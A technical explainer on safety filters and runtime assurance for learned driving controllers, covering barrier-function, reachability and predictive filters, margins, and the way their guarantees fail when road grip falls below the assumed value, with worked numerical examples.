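# Performance and robustness in safety-filtered driving controllers: the cost of reduced conservativeness

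## Safety filters around learned driving controllers

A safety filter sits between a controller and a vehicle. It checks each action the controller proposes, such as a steering angle and an acceleration, and passes, changes or replaces it to keep the vehicle from crashing. Engineers use a safety filter when they want the performance of a controller that nobody has proved safe. The wider practice of monitoring an unproved controller in operation and overriding it when needed is called runtime assurance. In driving, the unproved controller is often a learned controller, which is a driving policy obtained by training, usually a neural network.

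A safety filter slows the car when it overrides a good action, so designers are tempted to make it intervene later. How much safety this sacrifices depends on what the filter guarantees and under which assumptions.

### Why a learned controller needs guarding

A neural network trained on enough data often drives well, but only on inputs that resemble its training data. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, describe a racing policy that drives a familiar track flawlessly and then steers into a wall once the lighting changes or the tyres lose grip. The failure comes without warning because a steering command is a number that does not show whether the network is still in conditions like those it was trained on.

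*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems beyond unfamiliar inputs. An attacker can make the network produce a wrong answer with high confidence by changing its input too slightly for a person to notice. A sound command may also arrive late, because the software and graphics processors that run neural networks are designed for a good average response time, not a good worst case.

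Testing before deployment finds some of these faults, but it cannot show that the car will meet only situations its designers anticipated. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for adding a runtime check for this reason. A filter is attractive because it treats the network as a black box. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note that proving the filter correct gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the proof when they retrain the controller. They also warn against using a filter to make up for having no confidence in the controller.

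### Which states count as safe

A car can be unsafe before it crashes. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which can no longer avoid the collision. A filter that intervened only on contact, or at some fixed small distance, would act too late.

The filter therefore works with a smaller set of states, the certified set, from which a fallback controller can avoid failure. The fallback controller is trusted and usually simple, such as full braking. For example, a vehicle braking in a straight line from speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its state is in the certified set if the free distance ahead is at least that long.

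The value of a is an assumption about the tyres and the road. This and the proof's other assumptions (the equations of motion, the size of disturbances such as wind, and the quality of the sensing) make up the verified envelope. Some papers call this envelope the filter's operational design domain.

### One action on its way through the filter

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that very different designs share three parts: the fallback controller, a monitor that checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the vehicle safe after a proposed action, and an intervention rule that determines what the vehicle does.

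*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a small simulated rover with numbers simple enough to work through by hand. The rover brakes at up to 1.6 m/s², chooses an action every 0.1 s, and must stop at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle, plus 0.01 m to allow for parts of an obstacle that fall between two sensor beams. Suppose it is moving at 0.6 m/s with an obstacle 0.40 m ahead, and the neural network proposes full acceleration.

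The monitor simulates the proposed action for one step of 0.1 s, after which the rover would be moving at 0.76 m/s, about 0.33 m from the obstacle. Braking from that speed takes 0.18 m, and the two allowances raise the distance needed to 0.39 m. The action fails the check, so the intervention rule discards it and the rover brakes instead, stopping about 0.29 m from the obstacle. If the network had proposed holding the rover's speed, the rover would have had 0.34 m left and needed 0.32 m, so the action would have passed unchanged.

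A less drastic intervention rule than switching to full braking is to use the action closest to the proposed one that still passes. Here it would cut the acceleration from 1.6 to 0.4 m/s², where the room left and the room needed are both 0.338 m. The rover would keep moving but end the step with no margin.

A switching filter also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the danger clears, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Phan and colleagues return control only when the nearest obstacle is far enough away that no override can occur for several steps. For this rover, that distance is 0.81 m.

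### The main families of filter

**Simplex switching**, the simplest arrangement, uses a monitor to switch between an unverified high-performance controller and a trusted fallback controller. The rover's filter works this way, as does the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters. In the F-16 system, the human pilot is the unverified controller, and the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 it recovered a student's aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground after the student lost consciousness in a turn.

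The name "Simplex" comes from work by Sha and others in the 1990s; *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates its origin to twenty years earlier. According to Nesti and colleagues, the architecture was first meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while the system ran. That explains why the new controller stayed disabled after one unsafe proposal until someone re-enabled it. This suits a trial, but not a car that has to finish its journey.

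Neural Simplex (Phan and colleagues, 2019) added the rule for returning control to the network and retrained the network while the fallback controller was driving. In 1,000 test runs without the filter, the original network proposed an action that would have triggered an override in 100 runs, and the retrained network did so in 8. This is a large improvement, but it was measured in simulation with a single obstacle field, and the 8 remaining runs are a reason to keep the filter. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the requirement that engineers prove the fallback controller safe in advance. Its method checks the fallback controller's output at runtime instead, so even the fallback may be a neural network.

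**Barrier-function filters** replace the yes-or-no check with a measured quantity. A barrier function h is positive inside the certified set and zero on its edge. At each time step the filter allows only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state),

where the decay rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of h that the car may use up in one step. With h at 10 m and γ at 0.1, the next step must leave at least 9 m, and the one after that at least 8.1 m. The car can approach the edge but not cross it, and a smaller γ makes it slow down sooner. The filter usually picks the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, so its corrections are smooth. The hard part is finding a valid h. Hsu and colleagues report that the known methods work for restricted classes of system and scale badly, and Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate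 Functions*, add that limits on the controls (a car can only brake so hard) complicate the design.

**Reachability filters** compute the largest certified set that any fallback controller could achieve. The calculation starts from a function g(x) that measures how far state x is from failure, and works backwards in time:

V(x) = min { g(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state) }.

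The value V of a state is the smaller of its present distance from failure and the highest value the car can guarantee at the next step under the worst-case disturbance. Repeating this calculation until V stops changing gives the best fallback action in each state and the safe set, which contains all states where V is zero or more. The filter needs to act only at the edge of this set. However, if the controller keeps pushing the car towards the edge, control alternates rapidly between the controller's commands and the fallback's. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. The race-track car in Wang and colleagues' running example has five: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turn rate.

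**Predictive filters** check each proposed action by simulation instead of computing the whole set of safe states. At each step they simulate the action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allow the action if the simulated car reaches a state known to be safe, typically standstill, without a collision. If the check fails, the filter uses the fallback verified one step earlier. More elaborate versions optimise the fallback trajectory online, or simulate every trajectory that the assumed disturbances allow instead of a single one. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses racing as its benchmark because driving at a car's physical limits forces a choice between performance and caution.

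These families overlap. A reachability value function is a valid barrier function where it is smooth. Other filters obtain h by simulating a fallback manoeuvre, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) treats these "backup" barrier functions and two predictive methods as variants of one scheme. For an assessor, the family matters less than the choice of fallback controller and the assumptions about it in the proof.

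### The guarantee, and the clause that fails in the wet

All these filters aim to guarantee that a car starting in the certified set never reaches failure, whatever the learned controller proposes, as long as the verified envelope holds.

Hsu and colleagues prove this for any filter that meets two conditions. First, the monitor must pass an action only if the fallback controller can keep the car safe from every state to which that action might lead, under every disturbance within the assumed bounds. Second, the intervention rule must never output an action that fails the check when the fallback action would pass. In the starting state the fallback action passes, so whatever the filter outputs also passes. The car therefore reaches another state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe, and the same reasoning applies there. Borquez and Fisac make explicit an assumption in this last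 step, that the monitor also recognises the new state as certified. The filter preserves the option of using the fallback controller throughout the drive, even if that controller never takes over.

A safety filter's guarantee can fail when the road is wetter than its proof assumed. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s with 30 m of clear road, and its filter was built for braking at 8 m/s². The computed stopping distance is 25 m, so the monitor passes the state with 5 m to spare. If the wet surface allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m. The car started in the certified set as the engineers computed it, and the filter checked every action as designed. However, the guarantee holds only within the verified envelope, and the friction coefficient μ between tyre and road has dropped below the assumed minimum. The computed set therefore includes states from which the real car cannot stop in time.

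This is a case of model mismatch, a difference between the real vehicle or road and the model behind the filter. The guarantee is lost, but a crash is not certain, because the filter keeps working with a wrong stopping distance and any spare room it leaves may or may not cover the error. Engineers can also prove the filter for a lower grip from the start, which brings the wet road inside the verified envelope but makes the certified set smaller and the car slower on dry days.

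Safety filters rely on other assumptions besides the obvious one about grip. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists sufficiently fresh estimates of the vehicle's state, a filter that meets its control deadlines, and enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. Even a perfect braking model is of little use if the estimate of the obstacle's position is half a second old.

### Margin and conservativeness

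The margin is the distance, or other measured room, that the filter keeps between the car and the edge of the certified set. Conservativeness is how much margin a filter keeps, and a filter that keeps less is more permissive. By Borquez and Fisac's definition, filter A is at least as conservative as filter B if, in every certified state and for every action the learned controller might propose, A's output leaves at least as much margin as B's, as measured by the same monitor. When a car approaches an obstacle, a filter can meet this condition by braking earlier or harder. Because the condition covers every certified state, neither filter is more conservative if one leaves more room in corners and the other leaves more on straights.

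The margin left after the filter acts reflects the filter's conservatism more closely than the intervention rate, which is the share of time steps in which the filter changes the controller's action. The intervention rate also depends on the controller, so a strict filter paired with a timid controller may intervene less often than a lax filter paired with a reckless one. Hobbs and colleagues suggest counting activations as a sign of relative conservatism among filters guarding the same controller.

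A safety margin can be measured in time instead of distance. For the F-16 system, engineers measured it as the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. Test pilots dove toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From those runs, the engineers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and a recovery that starts with less time left does not count as a nuisance to the pilot. The system's requirements ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". This ranking makes sense because pilots could switch the system off, and one of them said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

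### Certified set, verified envelope and competence

Discussions of filtered controllers often conflate three conditions, any one of which can fail while the other two hold. The certified set concerns the car's current position, speed and heading. The verified envelope concerns whether the vehicle and its environment match the proof's assumptions. The learned controller's competence depends on whether its inputs resemble its training data.

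A controller trained only on left-hand bends may propose something absurd when it meets a right-hand bend on dry asphalt. The verified envelope still holds, so the filter's guarantee stands and the worst outcome is a slow, jerky corner. On a familiar left-hand bend in heavy rain, the controller may or may not steer sensibly, and the filter no longer guarantees anything. An unfamiliar bend in the rain is the worst combination because the controller and the filter are both unreliable, and only the margin is left to absorb their errors.

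Borquez and Fisac object to running a permissive filter inside the verified envelope and a strict one outside it, because a car on the road cannot, in general, detect when its filter's assumptions have stopped holding.

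## Calculating what a margin is worth when assumptions fail

Engineers have to choose a filter's margin before they know which of its assumptions will fail, so they need to calculate how large an error in each assumption the margin would absorb. The calculation is short for a car braking in a straight line. It is longer for a barrier-function filter, and the standard result seems at first to show that the wrong filter is better.

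### Writing down the assumptions

The first assumption is that the filter's equations of motion are accurate. Many filters use a kinematic model, in which the car goes exactly where its wheels point, but real tyres can supply only so much sideways force before they slide. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), a filter whose barrier was valid only for a kinematic model left the track or collided in 29 to 35% of simulated racing episodes, because the simulated tyres reached their force limit.

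The next quantity is the minimum grip μ. Borquez and Fisac built their racing filter for μ = 1.05 and then lowered the simulated grip to 0.6 without updating the filter. The examples below use the same two values.

Engineers need to record both the maximum size of a disturbance and where it enters the system. In *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025) illustrate why the entry point matters with a car following another at a set distance. A disturbance to the car's acceleration acts where the brakes act, so the brakes can cancel it directly (a "matched" disturbance). An error in the closing speed changes the gap itself before the brakes have had any effect (an "unmatched" disturbance). Most robust barrier methods, they report, handle only matched disturbances, so a bound on acceleration errors alone doesn't cover the unmatched ones.

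Barrier guarantees also assume that the vehicle applies each command exactly, as *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, list the usual reasons it does not: slow actuators, delays, rounding of the command, saturation and noise. Delay is the easiest to convert into a distance. At 20 m/s, a vehicle whose brakes respond 0.1 s late travels an extra 2 m.

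A filter that runs every 0.02 s lets a car at 20 m/s travel 0.4 m between checks, and discrete-time proofs often cover only the moments of checking. The time step is also needed to interpret the decay rate γ, which limits how much h can fall per step. With γ = 0.08, h can fall by 34% in a tenth of a second if the step is 0.02 s, but by only 8% if the step is 0.1 s.

The sensing entry should give the error and age of each estimate. If the true speed is 21 m/s and the filter uses 20, the car needs 2 m more to stop than the filter calculates. Finally, the engineer has to state who could tamper with the monitor's inputs. According to Al-Eryani (2026) in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, runtime-assurance guarantees assume that the monitor receives either the true state or one with random, bounded error, so they don't cover false data from an attacker.

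### From metres of margin to grip

On a flat road the hardest braking the tyres allow is μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², so the stopping distance v²/(2a) becomes

d = v² / (2μg).

From 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 19.4 m at μ = 1.05 and 34.0 m at μ = 0.6. A filter built for the higher grip, with no margin, starts full braking 19.4 m from the obstacle. If μ is actually 0.6, the car needs another 14.6 m to stop.

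A margin of m metres makes the filter brake that much sooner. The car then stops in time as long as the real grip is at least

assumed grip × d / (d + m),

where d is the stopping distance at the assumed grip.

| Margin at 20 m/s | Lowest grip at which the car stops in time | Outcome if the grip is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | Hits the obstacle at 13.1 m/s |
| 5 m | 0.83 | Hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s |
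| 15 m | 0.59 | Stops 0.4 m short of it |

The 5 m margin is too small for this road, but it still reduces the car's energy at impact by about a third compared with no margin.

The same 5 m margin covers a larger loss of grip at low speed than at high speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Grip can fall to μ = 0.52 at 10 m/s, but only to 0.94 at 30 m/s. To tolerate μ = 0.6 at any speed, the margin has to be 75% of the dry stopping distance, which is 3.6 m at 10 m/s and 32.8 m at 30 m/s. Engineers can therefore use one setting for all speeds if they state the margin as a fraction of the stopping distance.

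Errors that occur together share the same margin. If the brakes respond 0.1 s late, the car uses 2 m of the 5 m margin before it starts braking. The remaining 3 m is enough only if grip is at least 0.91, whereas the full 5 m allows grip as low as 0.83. An assessor of a filter with a 5 m margin needs to know which errors the margin has to cover and whether they can occur together. Rain, for example, lowers grip and also degrades cameras.

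### The price in speed

Suppose the car can detect obstacles only 20 m ahead, perhaps because of a bend, and must always be able to stop within that distance. A filter designed for μ = 1.05 permits up to 20.3 m/s, while one designed for μ = 0.6 permits up to 15.3 m/s. At the lower limit, the car is 24% slower and takes 65 seconds to cover a kilometre instead of 49.

The engineer could get the same speed limit by leaving the assumed grip at 1.05 and adding a margin of 8.6 m. But the two designs give the same limit only at this sight distance. With 60 m of clear road, a car driving as fast as the 8.6 m margin permits can tolerate grip only down to 0.90, whereas the filter designed for μ = 0.6 still tolerates 0.6. Lowering the assumed grip is usually better when grip is the main worry, because the margin then grows with speed. A fixed distance suits errors that do not grow with speed, such as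 an error in the position of a wall.

Designing for the worst case has a second drawback. Wang, Xiao and Zhang note that a large disturbance bound may leave the filter with no action that satisfies its own condition. This would happen to a filter proved for μ = 0.3 if engineers switched it on in a car doing 18 m/s with 20 m of clear road. At that friction the car would need 55 m to stop, so even full braking would fail the filter's check.

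### A bounded disturbance at every step

In the stopping calculation, the margin is a fixed distance. In a barrier-function filter, the decay rate γ also affects how much room the car keeps, so the engineer needs to know how much protection a given γ provides when the model is wrong.

Suppose that every step leaves h lower than the model predicted by at most δ. The filter chooses an action that would satisfy the barrier condition on its model, so the real car satisfies

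h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state) − δ.

Now suppose h is at −δ/γ, which is outside the certified set. The right-hand side becomes −δ/γ + δ − δ, which equals −δ/γ. So if h starts at or above −δ/γ, it can never fall below that value. There, the recovery the filter requires in each step cancels the disturbance. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) prove this result in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, writing α for 1 − γ.

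A closing-speed error of 1 m/s causes a disturbance δ of about 0.02 m in a step of 0.02 s. The floor is then −0.25 m at γ = 0.08 and −0.036 m at γ = 0.55, the strictest and most permissive settings in Borquez and Fisac's racing simulation. At γ = 1, the floor rises to −0.02 m. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that the barrier condition at this setting reduces to requiring that the next h not be negative.

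The bound favours the permissive filter because γ has opposite effects on the two sides of the edge. While h is positive, a large γ lets the car lose room quickly. Once h is negative, the same condition requires the car to recover at least a fraction γ of the shortfall in each step, so a large γ forces a fast return. With a small γ, the car must approach the edge slowly but may also return slowly, so a persistent disturbance can carry it further out.

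An engineer can convert the floor into a margin by moving the edge inwards by δ/γ, so that the worst case ends at the true edge. By this calculation, the strict filter needs an extra 0.25 m and the permissive one needs less than 4 cm.

The floor is pessimistic for random disturbances because it is calculated for a full-size push in the same direction at every step. Cosner and colleagues simulated a simple system with γ = 0.01 and random disturbances of up to 1 unit, for which the worst-case floor is −100. But the disturbances averaged zero, so they mostly cancel, and with a standard deviation of at most a third of a unit, h would typically stray only 2 or 3 units from zero. Cosner and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, which gives a less conservative answer. The worst case is more relevant for a wet road, because low grip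 lengthens every braking step and the errors do not cancel.

### Input-to-state safety

The floor is one form of a more general property called input-to-state safety. A controller has this property if, under disturbances, it keeps the vehicle inside a set somewhat larger than the original safe set. The larger set grows with the disturbance and equals the original when there is no disturbance. Researchers introduced the notion in 2016, and *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) gave a way to design barrier functions for it.

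The theory usually treats time as continuous. Let c be the continuous-time counterpart of γ, and let s measure how strongly the control input affects h. An ordinary barrier filter requires h to change at a rate of at least −c·h. The input-to-state version adds a term:

rate of change of h ≥ −c·h + s²/ε,

where ε is a positive number chosen by the designer. Suppose the input that the vehicle receives differs from the command by at most D. That error can lower the rate by at most s·D. Now s²/ε − s·D can never be less than −εD²/4, whatever the value of s, so the real rate is at least −c·h − εD²/4. It follows that h cannot fall below

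−εD² / (4c)

if it starts above that value. Halving ε halves the possible excursion beyond the edge.

The drawback is that the extra term acts everywhere, including far inside the safe set where the vehicle is in no danger. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, let ε depend on h instead:

ε(h) = ε₀ · e^(λh).

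When λ is positive, ε is small near the boundary of the safe set and large in the interior, so the filter adds caution only when the vehicle is near the boundary.

Alan and colleagues (2022) give settings for an inverted pendulum that show how much this helps. Their h is 1 when the pendulum stands upright and still, and 0 at the edge of the safe set. A fixed ε of 0.15 and the tunable form with ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 12 both guarantee that h stays above about −0.1. The multiplier 1/ε, which sets the size of the extra term, is 6.7 everywhere in the fixed version. In the tunable version it is 6.6 at the guaranteed lower bound, but only 2 at the edge and 0.05 at h = 0.3, so the extra term barely interferes in the interior.

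The 2021 paper compares the fixed and tunable versions in a detailed simulation of a heavy truck following a vehicle that brakes hard from 15 m/s. With ε fixed at 2.5, the truck left the safe set. With ε fixed at 1.5, it stayed inside but kept a longer gap when driving at constant speed, which would invite other drivers to cut in. The tunable version avoided both problems. The authors later tested the approach on a real truck.

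Both versions need an estimate of D to express the guarantee in metres. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, try to avoid needing one by adding a term that grows like 1/h as the vehicle nears the edge. The term eventually outweighs any bounded disturbance, which creates a buffer zone. To avoid dividing by zero at the edge, they add a small constant to h in practice. They advise choosing this constant with the known disturbance bound in mind, so following this advice still requires knowing the bound. The method also relies on a correction that can grow without limit, which a car's brakes cannot supply.

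### Disturbance and lost control authority

In Borquez and Fisac's low-grip simulation, the permissive filter crashed in 10 of 60 laps and the strict one in none, even though the floor −δ/γ implies that a permissive filter should cope better with model error. This is probably because the bound describes a car that is pushed off course but can still steer and brake as its model predicts. Low grip reduces that ability, which engineers call control authority.

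The assumption is explicit in the proofs. Cosner and colleagues state that their filter guarantees safety only if an action satisfying the barrier condition exists. Their definition lets the input take any value, as do the definitions of input-to-state safety in both of Alan and colleagues' papers. But on a road with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.6, a car cannot brake harder than 5.9 m/s², whatever the command.

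Input-to-state safety cannot offset the braking shortage as it would another disturbance, because it works by commanding a stronger correction. If the filter commands 10.3 m/s² and the car brakes at 5.9 m/s² on the wet road, the input error is 4.4 m/s². A stronger command would not make the car brake harder, so the error would grow by exactly as much as the command.

In the stopping example, let h be the free distance ahead minus the stopping distance computed for dry road. Under full braking on dry road, h stays constant because each metre the car travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre. No action can raise h, so once h is negative, the car cannot make the recovery that the floor relies on, even with full grip. On the wet road, full braking at 20 m/s reduces h by 0.17 m per 0.02 s step. By the time the car stops, h has fallen by 14.6 m, the overrun calculated earlier.

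Having room before the car reaches the limit of its tyres can still help. A small γ provides this room by making the filter act sooner. At the fastest decay the filter permits, h falls from 1 m to 0.1 m in about 28 steps at γ = 0.08 and about 3 steps at γ = 0.55. With a step of 0.02 s, these take 0.56 s and 0.06 s respectively. Brakes with a lag of 0.1 s would hardly have begun to respond in 0.06 s.

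This can decide the outcome for a small car approaching a wall at 2.5 m/s. The car's filter assumes μ = 1.05, runs every 0.02 s and applies the gentlest braking that satisfies the barrier condition, while the learned controller keeps commanding a constant speed. The filter first intervenes when one more step at full speed would reduce h by more than a fraction γ.

At γ = 0.08 the filter starts braking when h is 0.63 m, gently at first and then harder, but it never commands more than about 5.3 m/s². The wet road can supply that, so the car behaves exactly as the model predicts and stays in the certified set, even though the assumed grip is wrong. At γ = 0.55 the filter does not start braking until h is 0.09 m. Within a few steps it commands more than 8 m/s², but the tyres deliver only 5.9 m/s². The car needs about 0.2 m more to stop than it has, and it hits the wall at roughly 1.5 m/s.

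This explanation of the crashes is an inference from the derivation, supported by a calculation for straight-line braking, and Borquez and Fisac do not test it. But their cars crashed at sharp corners, where steering and braking share the tyres' grip, and their learned controller had not trained on corners that sharp. An experiment could test the explanation by recording how often each filter commands more force than the tyres can supply. If the explanation is right, the permissive filter should do so far more often on the slippery track.

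The decay rate hardly affects safety when the car can carry out every correction. In the traffic simulations of *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), the vehicles avoided collisions at all four decay rates tested, from 0.1 to 1, and only the lowest rate reduced traffic flow. Engineers who expect small disturbances and dependable grip can therefore choose a permissive γ and move the edge inwards by δ/γ. If they expect grip to fall, this margin does not protect the car, and they need a filter that intervenes while the tyres can still carry out its commands.

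Even a strict γ cannot replace a realistic grip assumption at higher speeds. The distance at which the filter first intervenes grows in proportion to speed, but the shortfall on a wet road grows with the square of speed. If the same car approaches the wall at 20 m/s, the strict filter first acts when h is 5 m and the permissive one when h is 0.7 m. On the wet road, the car overruns by about 12 m with the strict filter and 14 m with the permissive one.

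## Choosing how conservative the filter should be

Engineers do not usually set a filter's margin directly. They choose six settings, and the margin results from all of them together.

| Setting | How to relax it | What the car gains | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay rate γ | Raise it | Full speed until closer to the edge | Late corrections that need more force than the tyres can supply |
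| Intervention threshold | Lower it | Fewer and later interventions | Delays and errors in h that use up the room before the fallback takes effect |
| Assumed disturbance and grip | Assume smaller disturbances or more grip | Higher permitted speed | A real stopping distance longer than the computed one |
| Prediction horizon | Lengthen or shorten it, depending on the design | Fewer overrides | Predictions that come out wrong, or a switch that comes too late |
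| Fallback controller | Use a more capable one | A larger certified set | A manoeuvre that fails when grip or space is missing |
| Rule for returning control | Return it sooner | Less time under the fallback | Rapid alternation, or a second emergency with less room |

These settings make a filter less conservative in two different ways. Raising γ or lowering the threshold keeps less margin to the same certified set. A better fallback, or a more accurate calculation, enlarges the set itself. The second way looks free because the proof still holds, but a larger set also lets the car operate closer to the limits of the model. (Assuming more grip enlarges the set too, but the extra states are safe only if the road really has that grip.)

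### Decay rate and intervention threshold

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at constant speed v and its barrier-function filter runs every Δt seconds. The filter first intervenes when

h = v · Δt / γ.

At 20 m/s with a step of 0.02 s, raising γ from 0.08 to 0.16 moves that point from 5 m to 2.5 m. Doubling γ again moves it only another 1.25 m. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first small relaxations, while the braking the filter must command later keeps rising as γ increases.

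The small car approaching a wall at 2.5 m/s stopped in time on the wet road at γ = 0.08, but with the first doubling, to γ = 0.16, it hits the wall at roughly 0.7 m/s. The car keeps full speed for another 0.31 m, and the peak command rises to almost 8 m/s², more than the wet road can supply.

A switching filter has a threshold instead of a decay rate, and applies the fallback in full once h falls to that threshold. For the same car on the wet road, a threshold of 0.28 m is enough, which covers 0.23 m for the longer stopping distance and 0.05 m for the distance the car travels between checks. Both filters stop the car in time, but the switching filter lets it keep full speed until it is 0.58 m from the wall, compared with 0.93 m under the barrier filter at γ = 0.08.

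So a threshold is more efficient for an obstacle straight ahead. But every intervention is then an emergency stop, and a car braking as hard as its tyres allow has no grip left for steering.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, compared late, abrupt intervention with early, smooth intervention in a study of 83 people. The participants drove a powerful GT3 car around the Silverstone circuit in Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator, with a weaker car to overtake. One group of 29 had a filter that took over completely at the edge of the certified set. Another 29 had a barrier filter that acted earlier and chose the permitted action nearest to the driver's own. The remaining 25 had no filter. Both filters used the same learned estimate of how safe each state was. (In the paper, γ is the fraction of that value that must remain after a step, so it equals 1 minus the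 decay rate used here.)

The early filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time and the late one during 19.7%, but the early filter's average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305. Drivers with the early filter felt more in control and found the ride smoother. They also had significantly fewer failures per minute than drivers without a filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in failures or lap times, so Oh and colleagues found no measurable loss of speed from intervening earlier.

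This evidence is only suggestive for a learned controller. Unlike a trained network with fixed weights, the human drivers could learn how a filter behaves and see on-screen arrows showing each correction. One filter also acted both later and more forcefully than the other, so the study cannot separate the effects of timing and smoothness. The simulator used ideal weather, an optimum track and no tyre wear, so the study did not test which filter works better when grip falls.

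### Assumed braking, and the gap to the car ahead

In traffic, the filter also needs an assumption about other vehicles. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, includes a formula for the minimum following distance:

gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula covers a front car that brakes at up to B and a rear car that accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

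Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s². The rear car then needs 47 m to stop. If the engineer assumes the front car can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m and the gap must be 22 m. If the engineer assumes 6 m/s² instead, the front car needs 33.3 m and the gap shrinks to 13.7 m. With cars 4.5 m long, a lane at the shorter gap carries about 46% more cars per hour.

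The shorter gap fails if the front car does brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car then responds as poorly as the formula allows, it hits the front car at a closing speed of about 8.6 m/s.

Rain matters less here than when the obstacle is a wall, because it also lengthens the front car's stopping distance. If a wet road limits both cars to braking at 5 m/s², the required gap is 14.4 m. The 22 m gap is more than enough, and the 13.7 m gap is only 0.7 m too short. The assumed difference in braking between the two cars matters more, because a leading car with much better tyres is more dangerous than a road that is equally slippery for both.

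### Prediction horizon and the moment of switching

A natural rule for a predictive filter is to let the learned controller continue as long as the simulated car does not crash within the prediction horizon, the length of time the filter simulates. Musau and colleagues (2022), in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, applied reachability-based switching to F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth-scale race cars. As the car drove, their filter computed the states it could reach and switched to a safe controller when these included a collision.

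Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, use a small counterexample to show that looking one step ahead does not guarantee safety. Their system has a starting state, a middle state and a crash. The unverified controller moves the system from the start to the middle, and from there both it and the fallback controller lead to the crash. A filter that looks one step ahead allows the first action because the middle state is not a crash, but after that action the fallback can no longer prevent one.

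Looking further ahead does not fix the rule, because with any finite horizon a crash can become unavoidable before the filter detects it. For example, at 30 m/s with a one-second horizon, the filter checks only the next 30 m, but the car needs 43.7 m to stop even at μ = 1.05.

Switching to the fallback when the next state would leave the certified set avoids this problem, but it can be needlessly cautious. In a second counterexample by Miller and colleagues, the fallback would crash from the middle state, but the unverified controller would return safely to the start. Always using the unverified controller would be safe here, but the filter never allows it to act.

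*Backup-Based Safety Filters* compares three filters that differ in how well they handle such states. Model Predictive Shielding simulates the main controller for one step and the fallback after that. The gatekeeper method simulates the main controller for longer and looks for the latest moment when switching to the fallback would still work. If it finds one, the main controller keeps driving. Gatekeeper therefore accepts every state that Model Predictive Shielding accepts, and sometimes more. The backup barrier function adjusts the action so that the fallback remains available throughout.

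The difference was large in a simulated highway scenario with a detailed tyre model. The car's own lane was clear, another vehicle occupied the adjacent lane, and the fallback was a lane change to the empty lane beyond it. The main controller kept control 100% of the time under gatekeeper, 67.5% under Model Predictive Shielding and 60.8% under the backup barrier function. The last two made the car change lanes unnecessarily to keep the fallback available, even though the car did not need it.

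In another scenario, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept past. The fallback was to hide in a side pocket. Only gatekeeper reached the goal, and the other two kept retreating to the pocket. The percentages are rough because they are averages over five trials per scenario, but the proof that gatekeeper accepts at least as many states as Model Predictive Shielding does not depend on them.

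Gatekeeper gives up the assurance that the fallback will work right now. While the car waits for the fallback to become available, it is safe only if the main controller does what the filter simulated. That assumption is reasonable for the hand-written path-following controllers in these tests, but much harder to meet for a neural network that steers from camera images, because the filter would have to predict the images too.

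The filter also has to predict further ahead. On the highway, its prediction could cover 6 s of the main controller and 3 s of the fallback, compared with about 3 s in total for Model Predictive Shielding. An error of 1 m/s in another vehicle's speed becomes a position error of 9 m over the longer prediction and 3 m over the shorter one. The comparison reports no test in which the vehicle or the traffic departed from the model, so it does not show how much the larger error matters.

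### Whether a larger certified set is free

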